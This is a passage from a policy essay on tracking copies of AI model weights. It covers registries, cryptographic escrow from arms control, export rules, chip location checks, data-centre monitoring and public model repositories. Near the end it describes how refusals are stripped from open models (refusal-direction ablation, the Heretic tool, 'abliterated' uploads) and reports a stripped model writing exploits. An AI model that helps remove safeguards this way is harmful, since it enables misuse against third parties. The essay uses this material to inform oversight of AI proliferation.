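McKernon and colleagues want national governments to run model registries directly, with little outsourcing. A regulator can punish false entries, while an industry body can punish only those made by its own members. But governments hold models too, so an agency running a ledger could end up tracking its own copies. Hadfield and colleagues suggested the US departments of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security as the first home for a registry. Energy would be an awkward choice for a ledger of copies because one of its laboratories, Los Alamos, received a copy of OpenAI's o3.

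An industry body could probably start soonest, since developers already cooperate on standards for signing models. But it would depend on its members for money and couldn't compel developers to join.

A public log can hide what its entries contain but not when they arrive. If a laboratory normally logs two transfers a week and then logs 40 in a day, its competitors will guess that a launch is coming. The laboratory could avoid this by adding dummy entries so that it submits the same number every day.

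Rival governments would probably do best to run separate logs and countersign each other's roots. Neither would have to show the other what its entries contained until an inspection. A government that only wants to keep track of its own companies could manage with a regulator and a few independent witnesses.

### Opening one entry at a time

A laboratory can log a separate commitment for each field of an entry, each with its own random number. It can then reveal which model an entry concerns without revealing who received it. Different readers could see different amounts:

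- The public sees the log's signed roots.
- A treaty partner sees the commitments, and the contents of the entries that it has a right to open.
- The national regulator can demand the contents of any entry.
- The laboratory keeps the contents and the random numbers.

Arms-control researchers have worked out how enemies could use such a scheme. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) considers talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the start, but North Korea feared that the list would give the United States targets if the talks collapsed. The proposed escrow would let North Korea commit to the whole list at once and reveal it one site at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes the escrow in its list of cryptographic tools.

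Suppose a state agrees to declare the data centres where it stores its most powerful AI models. A map divides its territory into eight squares, and the data centres are in squares 3 and 6.

1. The state writes a line of text for every square. The line for square 6 reads "data centre, 15 copies", and the line for square 5 reads "nothing".
2. It adds two random numbers to each line, a secret one of its own and one from the inspecting state, and hashes the result. This gives eight codes, H1 to H8.
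3. It combines the codes in pairs to make a Merkle tree and hands over only the root, which is 32 bytes long.
4. Months later, it opens square 6. It gives the inspector the line of text, both random numbers, and the codes H5, H78 and H1234.
5. The inspector hashes the text with the random numbers to get H6, and combines it with the other three codes to recompute the root, as in any inclusion proof.

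If the result matches the root from months before, the state has not changed what it declared for square 6. The inspector can then go there and count the copies.

The inspector learns nothing about the other seven squares. If the codes had been made without the state's secret random numbers, the inspector could hash the word "nothing" for each square, and the two codes that didn't match would be those of the data centres. The number from the inspecting state shows that the declaration is fresh, because nobody could have computed the codes before receiving that number.

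Including the empty squares lets the state prove where it declared nothing. Suppose a satellite photograph shows a large new building with cooling equipment in square 2. The inspecting state names the square, and the declaring state reveals its line for that square. If the line lists a data centre, the inspectors can wait for their scheduled visit. If the line reads "nothing", the declaring state has to accept a special inspection, which gives it a reason to declare everything at the outset.

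A real country needs a finer grid. Philippe and colleagues put points about a mile apart across North Korea:

420 × 360 = 151,200 points.

They expected only 100 to 200 of these to be real sites. Each point's position takes 18 bits, so the tree has 18 levels, and opening one point takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. A line can also contain a further commitment, so the state could first reveal that a data centre exists, and reveal the number of copies only when inspectors were about to visit.

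Inspectors are more likely to catch a false declaration if they choose which sites to open. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and has lied about ten of them. If inspectors visit 20 sites at random, they have about a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If the state decides the order, it can leave those ten until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might insist on choosing, and might begin with sites that other countries already knew about.

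The escrow suits data centres better than loose copies of a model. The North Korean plan assumes that the country would agree not to move weapons between sites and that satellites could watch for movement. A drive holding a model doesn't show up in a satellite photograph, and inspectors could search a square mile for weeks without finding it. A declaration also goes out of date as soon as a laboratory makes another copy.

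### Proving that an entry obeys the rules

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a prototype for records that keep changing. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of hidden entries that record its location, its condition and what people have done to it. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for repair, its owner sends the other country a commitment to a new entry and a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty. The proof might show that the warhead went to a permitted site without revealing which one. The prototype's developers demonstrated it to the US State Department in 2023.

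In a ledger of models, a laboratory could prove that a recipient was on an agreed list without naming the recipient, or that the total number of copies was below a limit. In tests of the warhead prototype, each proof took four and a half minutes to prepare, about 33 minutes to make and under 25 milliseconds to check. One machine could therefore handle about 38 entries a day. That might be enough for a laboratory that logs only stored copies, and it could add machines if it needed more.

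The proofs are slow partly because the prototype uses two hash functions, one American and one Russian. Neither country trusts the other's, so the software runs both and joins the results. Anyone trying to swap an entry's contents would have to defeat both functions, but the contents would leak if either function revealed its input. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate combinations that protect against both swaps and leaks. An agreement with China would raise the same problem of trust, since China has its own standard hash function, SM3.

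Opening one entry can also reveal something about another. In Perry's example, a country that reveals where a warhead was repaired also reveals where it was in the previous entry, because a repair doesn't move it. Similarly, a laboratory that opened an entry recording a deletion at one of its sites would reveal that a copy had been there. The warhead system therefore allows requests only at agreed intervals, and a ledger of models would need a similar limit.

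A zero-knowledge proof shows that an entry obeys the rules, but the entry can still be false. The warhead system relies on inventories that the two governments already keep, and Perry expects these to be accurate because a government that loses track of its own warheads puts itself in danger. Maintaining a second, fake inventory would also be risky. Laboratories have a similar but weaker reason to keep good records, since forgetting a backup usually does them no harm.

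### Thieves, trade secrets and surveillance

A list of every site that holds a powerful model would be worth stealing. Hadfield and colleagues wanted their registry to be highly secure for a similar reason, although it would not have listed sites. A thief who broke into a log of commitments would get only codes, since the laboratories would keep the contents. This protection disappears if a regulator collects the contents in one database, so it would be safer for the regulator to ask the laboratories for the contents of entries when it needs them.

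The random numbers need protection too. In the warhead prototype, each country generates all of its random numbers from one secret key, which saves storage. If a ledger of models did the same, anyone who stole a key could test guesses at the contents of old entries, and the limited number of data centres would make guessing easier. Changing the key often could reduce the damage.

Companies would also worry about revealing their partners and plans. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, replies that tax authorities see commercial details without publishing them. The comparison is fair for a national regulator, but less reassuring when the reader is a foreign government whose companies compete with the laboratory. Cryptographic commitments would hide most entries from that government, but its inspectors would still learn something from every entry they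 opened and every site they visited.

A ledger could also put researchers at risk by showing a government which outside scientists had copies of a closed model. Some of them might be looking for faults that the government or the developer would prefer not to discuss. If the ledger covered only the most powerful closed models, it would leave out most researchers, because those who work with open-weight models or query a model over the internet hold no copy that it would list. To protect the rest, the operator could log every request to open an entry. The log wouldn't prevent abuse, but a court or a parliament could use it to check whose entries the regulator had asked to see.

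### Open-weight developers

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. A ledger would have the same limitation because nobody could identify most of the recipients.

A more sensible rule would be to log copies of a model until its developer publishes it, and then close the model's account with a single entry. This would add very little work for open-weight developers. But other developers could escape the record-keeping by publishing their models, which a government worried about proliferation would not want to encourage. Record-keeping is probably too small a burden to persuade most companies to publish, but heavy inspections might be enough.

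### The off-switch

The hardest objection to answer concerns the power a registry could give a government. Hadfield wants commercial buyers, as well as developers, to face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers face penalties for failing to check that a new employee may legally work. Because buyers would have to keep checking, a government could halt a model's commercial use quickly by suspending its registration. Hadfield calls this an off-switch and suggests that software might check a model's status every time someone uses it.

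The off-switch would be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous. It would also let a government shut down a company it disliked, or threaten to. In defence of the idea, Hadfield stresses that developers would only have to disclose information, not meet any standard or pass any test. But if a government can suspend a registration because of what a developer discloses, the registration works much like a licence.

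Removing the off-switch would make the ledger less threatening but easier to ignore. A ledger needs some way to enforce its use, as browsers enforce certificate logging by rejecting unlogged certificates. One compromise is to separate record-keeping from enforcement. The operator would have to accept every properly signed entry and could not suspend anything. A suspension would need a court's signature, would expire unless the court renewed it, and would appear publicly in the log.

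### What the law requires now

No law appears to require a shared ledger of model copies. The proposed registries would collect related information. The latest version of Hadfield's proposal covers a model's size, training and abilities, as well as the sources of its training data, the developer's test results and any risks the developer knows of. McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover if they fail to comply.

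Under a model registry, developers would register a model only before its public release, and could keep full details for just the most capable models in a family. Both rules reduce paperwork, but a ledger couldn't adopt either because it would also have to cover unreleased checkpoints. Hadfield writes that the United States has no registration scheme specific to AI, so even a registry, the simpler idea, remains a proposal there.

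In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ operations in training. They must also keep technical documentation, including how they distribute the model, and provide it on request. The internal registry in the EU's code of practice comes closer to a ledger, but signing the code is voluntary.

China already has registration schemes for algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, but they cover services that companies offer to the public rather than copies of models. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to running a model abroad if it contains restricted technology. They would not apply to letting foreigners query a model through an API, the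 connection that programs use to send requests to the model. A ledger of copies would make almost the same distinction, because it would record copies run abroad but not queries sent through an API.

China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, lists large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) adds that a separate registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement. If China adopts the draft, the approvals could give it an official record of which companies were allowed to export which models.

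The United States went further in January 2025 and then reversed course. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described three large exemptions:

- Models whose weights were already widely available.
- Closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight ones.
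- Exports by companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, except to countries under an arms embargo.

The second exemption would have made the control on each model temporary. If open-weight models lag closed ones by as much as Mozilla estimates, most closed models would have become exempt within half a year.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. People often describe this announcement as a withdrawal. But a year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect.

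On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. This removed the export classification for model weights, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, but its purpose is to control chips and access to them, not to record where models go.

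The US government no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights, so a US laboratory that filled in a ledger entry today might have no export licence to cite. Other export rules and sanctions could still apply to a particular recipient. Congress or the Commerce Department would have to create a new control for weights, or require developers to log transfers whether or not they need permission. A logging requirement might be easier to pass, because it would not stop anyone from exporting a model.

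### When the records conflict

A law would also have to specify what happens when two records don't match. Suppose a laboratory logs that it sent a drive containing a model to a partner company on 3 March, and the partner doesn't sign a receipt within the week the rules allow. The drive may be late, lost or stolen, or the partner may have it and be lying.

Perry's warhead system has a procedure for cases like this. In one example, Russia sends a warhead by train on a journey that must take between 72 and 80 hours under the treaty. A blizzard buries the tracks, and the train arrives a day late. Russia can't produce a proof that the journey obeyed the rules, so it marks the entry as an exception and reveals its explanation. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

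A ledger of models could handle the missing receipt in a similar way:

1. The laboratory and the partner get a few days to explain, and to add corrections that leave the original entries in place.
2. If their accounts differ, both open the relevant entries and show inspectors their access logs and delivery records.
3. If the inspectors can't settle the matter, it goes to a court when both companies are in one country, or to a joint commission when they are not.

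In the meantime, the ledger should list the copy as existing and the laboratory as responsible for it, because the laboratory was the last to sign for it. This would give senders a strong reason to get receipts. The same rule would work for deletions. Physical evidence should always outweigh an entry, so if inspectors found a copy that a company had recorded as deleted, the ledger would list it as existing and the company would have to explain it.

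Penalties are simple within one country, where a regulator can fine a company. Between governments, a commission could order extra inspections at the site involved or let the other side open more entries than usual. It should reserve harsher measures for a pattern of unexplained gaps. Drives sometimes get lost, and a government that expected punishment for every honest mistake would have a reason to stop reporting them.

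## Other ways to monitor the spread of AI

Governments could also follow the spread of AI by counting the chips it runs on, monitoring the data centres where developers train it, keeping the weights in a few guarded buildings, or watching public websites and gathering intelligence. Each would reveal things that a ledger of copies would miss, and people already use parts of all four.

### Why chips are easier to count than files

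Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes, but making another AI chip takes an advanced factory, and very few companies can design or build the best chips. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a register of their chips would cover most of it.

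Large numbers of chips are also hard to explain away because they need buildings and electricity. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An analyst can therefore see that something is odd without visiting the firm, but this check doesn't work for a model stored on a drive, which uses no electricity.

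*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a register could start. Inspectors first locate the chips using owners' reports, site visits or factory output. They then use security cameras or signals from the chips to make sure the chips stay there. Site visits could begin immediately, but only if the host country let inspectors in.

A count of chips can produce a shortfall, which a count of model copies usually can't. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000:

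136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for.

Grunewald reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The audit still gave investigators a number to ask about.

Without an official register, outsiders have to estimate where AI computing power is. Epoch AI used customs records to work out that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The lower figure excludes smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference.

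### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can't visit every data centre each week, so several proposals would have chips report their own location. A usual version works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

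Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server two milliseconds after the server sends a message, the chip is within about 200 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A fast reply therefore confirms that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a congested network.

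The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports mandatory checks, says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. Its weak point is the secret key. Someone who extracted it, perhaps with a physical attack like TEE.fail, could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer location checks meant for a chip in China.

Nvidia has already built something similar. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, and that it would come first to the company's Blackwell chips. But Nvidia stresses that its chips contain no tracking hardware, and customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler would not install it.

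The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three main options: audits at the buyer's site, certificates from a US company that controls the chips, and location checks through a trusted server. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would leave the choice to the Commerce Department and allow a year to put it into effect, instead of the original bill's 180 days. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the good practical objection that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.

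The bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a register of each exported chip's current location and user, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. Rehman notes that the department wouldn't have to do this but argues that it should, because the records could later help to verify a treaty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's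 *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of stricter chip measures on 3 December.

### Export rules and smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, and in December 2025 it began to license some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under those licences by November 2026.

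Until November, a Chinese company could generally use restricted chips legally if the chips stayed abroad. Megaspeed, for instance, installed Nvidia servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

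An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For Nvidia's H100, which manages about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

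990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips.

Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers.

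A threshold of 758 chips makes sense for a rule about large amounts of computing power, but it is far too high to catch a copied model. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 H100s can hold the model. A company could rent enough chips to hold more than 30 copies and stay below the threshold.

Evidence on how well the earlier controls worked is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that counts a faster chip as several H100s. The total depends heavily on how much smuggling nobody has noticed:

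If investigators have found 80% of it: 300,000 ÷ 0.8 = 375,000.

If they have found 10% of it: 300,000 ÷ 0.1 = 3,000,000.

Epoch AI considered detection rates across this range and discounted allegations that might be false. It then made a separate estimate by multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

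For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median estimate was 169,000 smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated about 140,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its model of Chinese sellers partly on the CNAS one. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment, that would be over a million chips, though this estimate is from December 2026 and may include another year of smuggling.

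Investigators can also compare trade records, because the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but it shows how two independent records of the same goods can reveal discrepancies to investigate. This method can't track AI models sent over the internet, because customs agencies don't record file transfers.

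Chip tracking needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers and, for inspections, of the countries that host the data centres, but not of the model's developer. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show what the chips are doing. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, although Moonshot disputes the filings. Even if the filings are right, knowing where those servers are doesn't show whether they run Kimi, a stolen model or a weather forecast. A register of US chips would also miss Huawei's, and people can run small models on ordinary computers that no register would cover.

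### Monitoring data centres and training runs

Governments could track AI models more directly by monitoring the places where developers train them. This would reveal new models that are not copies, which a ledger would record only if the developer chose to register them.

A training run is easier to notice than a copy because of its size. Take a model that just reaches the EU's reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed, which is fairly typical in training, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

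10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 billion chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours.

That would occupy 10,000 chips for 29 days. Copying the finished model to a drive takes a few hours and no AI chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments to concentrate on tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to find, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can rule out the sites that couldn't support a large run and check what the others are doing. Researchers have proposed several ways to check:

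- **Accounting for chip time**, to show that too little is left over for a forbidden training run.
- **Repeating some of the work**, as in Cankaya's design, but in a data centre that both sides trust.
- **Recognising training from outside.** Training and answering users may produce different patterns of power use. An owner could disguise these patterns, so inspectors would probably need temporary access to the software as well.
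- **A guard beside each chip.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor that could save evidence of what a chip is doing or limit which other chips it connects to. A tamper-proof enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it.
- **Slow connections between groups of chips.** Inspectors let 128 chips, for example, exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with everything else.

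The slow connections exploit a large difference between training and everyday use. Suppose each group of 128 chips has an outside connection of 10 megabits per second. If the group writes 100,000 tokens a second for its users, at four bytes each, it needs only 3.2 megabits per second. But if several groups are training a trillion-parameter model together, they have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. One full set of updates takes up about two terabytes:

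16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 1,600,000 seconds, or 18.5 days.

A training run normally involves many thousands of these exchanges. The same limit would slow a thief trying to send the weights out. But newer training methods exchange updates less often and compress them, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit.

Distributed training also makes accounts of chip time a weaker check. In the earlier example, a developer with 10,000 chips couldn't explain 300,000 chip-hours in a month. That is only about 4% of the chip time needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but 24 data centres with the same gap would together have enough for the whole run. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps across an entire country, including those at fairly small sites.

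These checks need far more cooperation than tracking chips does, since the owner has to let inspectors near its most valuable work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most of its methods need years of further research, and rates this goal as difficult. The guard processor may be the most promising, because engineers might be able to design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

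Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of large data centres without permission. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Estimates like this help a government judge which models a rival could train, but not which ones it has trained.

Monitoring only large training runs also misses most of the ways a finished model spreads. Someone with a stolen model can run it on a handful of chips, and fine-tuning it takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Distillation also takes less computing power than training from scratch. A rule written for training runs of 10²⁵ operations would not cover any of these.

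### Keeping the weights in a few guarded buildings

The opposite approach is to stop a model from spreading in the first place. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. How well this works depends on who is trying to get in, and RAND defined its five security levels by the attackers that each could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
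|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A treaty that relied on guarded buildings would need security close to level five, because the attackers would include other governments. In 2024, RAND judged that reaching that level would take years of further work.

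If the security held, inspectors could monitor how people use the model, which no ledger records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that many possible rules depend on monitoring every copy of a model in use. If inspectors monitored 49 of a model's 50 copies, anyone planning a cyberattack would use the other one. A company can change the instructions, filters and records of a model in its own building, but not those of a copy that someone has taken elsewhere. Inspectors may therefore be able to monitor how people use a model only if its weights are guarded from the start.

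Guarded data centres could also make a treaty less urgent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through chip controls and protected its model weights very well. Both conditions look hard to meet. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, smugglers had got hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls by the end of 2025. Security level four is still a goal for most data centres.

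A company can start guarding its weights without anyone else's agreement, but this becomes harder to keep up when customers want their own copies. Los Alamos, for example, runs o3 on a classified network, and a nuclear weapons laboratory is unlikely to send secret questions to a commercial data centre. Banks, hospitals and allied governments may want their own copies for similar reasons. Serving distant users from a few sites is less of a problem, since a signal can cross 10,000 kilometres of fibre in 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds. But a popular model may need more chips than a few secure sites can hold.

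There is little public evidence about how well any company has guarded its model weights. Outsiders can't tell a developer whose weights have never been stolen from one that hasn't noticed a theft. Guarding weights also doesn't stop the spread of models that are already public, and others can still distill a guarded model by training their own on its answers.

### Watching public repositories

Anyone can see which models people publish. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reported that Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, with over 200,000 companies among its customers and visitors. Hugging Face also publishes download counts, but these are a poor guide to how many people have a copy of a model.

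People who upload a derivative to a model-hosting site can name the model it came from and state whether they fine-tuned it, merged it, compressed it or added an adapter. The site uses these statements to draw family trees of models. These trees are a partial public record of derivatives, and they cover many more models than a ledger of closed models would. But uploaders can leave the parent out or name the wrong one. Running lineage tests could correct some of these entries.

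Monitoring the site also shows how people modify models after release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of 3 million. The true number could be higher because the count relies on uploaders to tag their own models.

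The safeguards are not hard to remove. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing that part made models much more likely to answer. A tool called Heretic now removes refusals from mainstream models. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says this only turns a model into "an answering machine", and many users probably have harmless reasons. But Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, which has several versions with refusals removed on the site, could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its restrictions.

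A ledger that closed a model's account on publication would show none of this. Hugging Face can at least take a model down. In early October, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive cyber". Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In November, the same creator still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards.

Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI.

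The purchase could help or hurt efforts to track the spread of AI. One company would both make most of the leading chips and run the main library of models. Nvidia could check uploads against a confidential list of registered hashes, or help investigators compare a suspicious download with the location of a customer's chips. But it would also have a commercial reason not to check thoroughly, because every new user of an open model might buy its chips. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to all developers and won't require Nvidia's hardware. If Chinese developers doubted this and moved to their own site, foreign observers might lose some of the download counts and model family trees they can see today.

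Monitoring public websites takes little cooperation, but it shows only what people choose to publish. A government wouldn't put a stolen model on Hugging Face, and a company that downloads an open model may change it privately and never upload the result.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies, journalists and employees can uncover, without help from the organisation under suspicion, what somebody is deliberately hiding, including a copy that the developer left out of its ledger. Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from such people. Epoch AI's estimate draws on reporting by journalists who spoke to sellers in China, including a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them.

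Public records can also reveal how AI hardware spreads. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to identify three ways restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. This kind of research works because buying and shipping chips creates invoices and customs records, whereas secretly copying a model may produce no paperwork.

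It may also involve very few people. Suppose everyone who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

With 200 people, for a secret training programme: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

With 2 people, for a secret copy on a drive: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%.

The 2% figure is invented, and in practice people influence one another, but a large programme is harder to keep secret than a copied file. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be more useful for finding hidden training runs, or a company-wide policy of false entries, than a single theft.

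*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work, partly because they have a strong precedent in other fields. They can also be used to check almost any claim, from how a company trained a model to how many chips a factory made. But when nobody reports a violation, it is unclear whether there is nothing to report or people are afraid to speak. It is therefore worth arranging legal protection and a safe place to send reports before a treaty depends on them. Intelligence agencies have a different problem, because showing their evidence may reveal how they got it. If a government accuses a rival but keeps its evidence secret, other countries often won't believe it.

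### Where a ledger would help and where it would duplicate

A ledger would add most where the other method can find something suspicious but can't tell whether it is allowed:

| Method | What a ledger would add | What it would duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Which models each site may hold | The list of sites and their owners |
| Monitoring data centres | Registered models to compare with what the chips are running | The record of when a developer trained a model |
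| Guarding the weights | A record of the exceptions, such as backups and customers' copies | Almost everything else, if the copies never move |
| Watching public repositories | Hashes and weight samples of closed models, to recognise a leak | Entries for open-weight models and their declared derivatives |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | A signed declaration to compare with a tip | Very little |

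The chip register and the model ledger would work best if they used the same numbering system for sites. If the register listed 800 chips at a site and the ledger listed no models there, inspectors could ask what the chips were for. They might have a legitimate use, such as scientific computing or running an open-weight model that the ledger didn't cover. If a company instead registered a copy of a model at a site with no AI chips, the copy would probably be a backup, and inspectors could check how the company protected it. Both comparisons would be much slower if the two lists used different names for the same building.

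Chip registers could also require both sender and recipient to sign, as the ledger does. Nvidia reportedly learned where Megaspeed's servers were by going to look for them, years after the first deliveries. If each data centre had signed one record when servers arrived and another when they left, the register would have lacked signatures from the two operators who said they had none of the servers. A smuggler could still bribe someone to sign, but would have to find a willing data centre for every shipment.

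A company that keeps all its copies in two or three guarded buildings would mostly not need a full ledger. An internal inventory and a record of every authorised removal would be enough, provided the company sent the signed roots to an outside witness. The case for a shared ledger is stronger when a developer licenses its model to dozens of customers, because no single building's guards can see all the copies.

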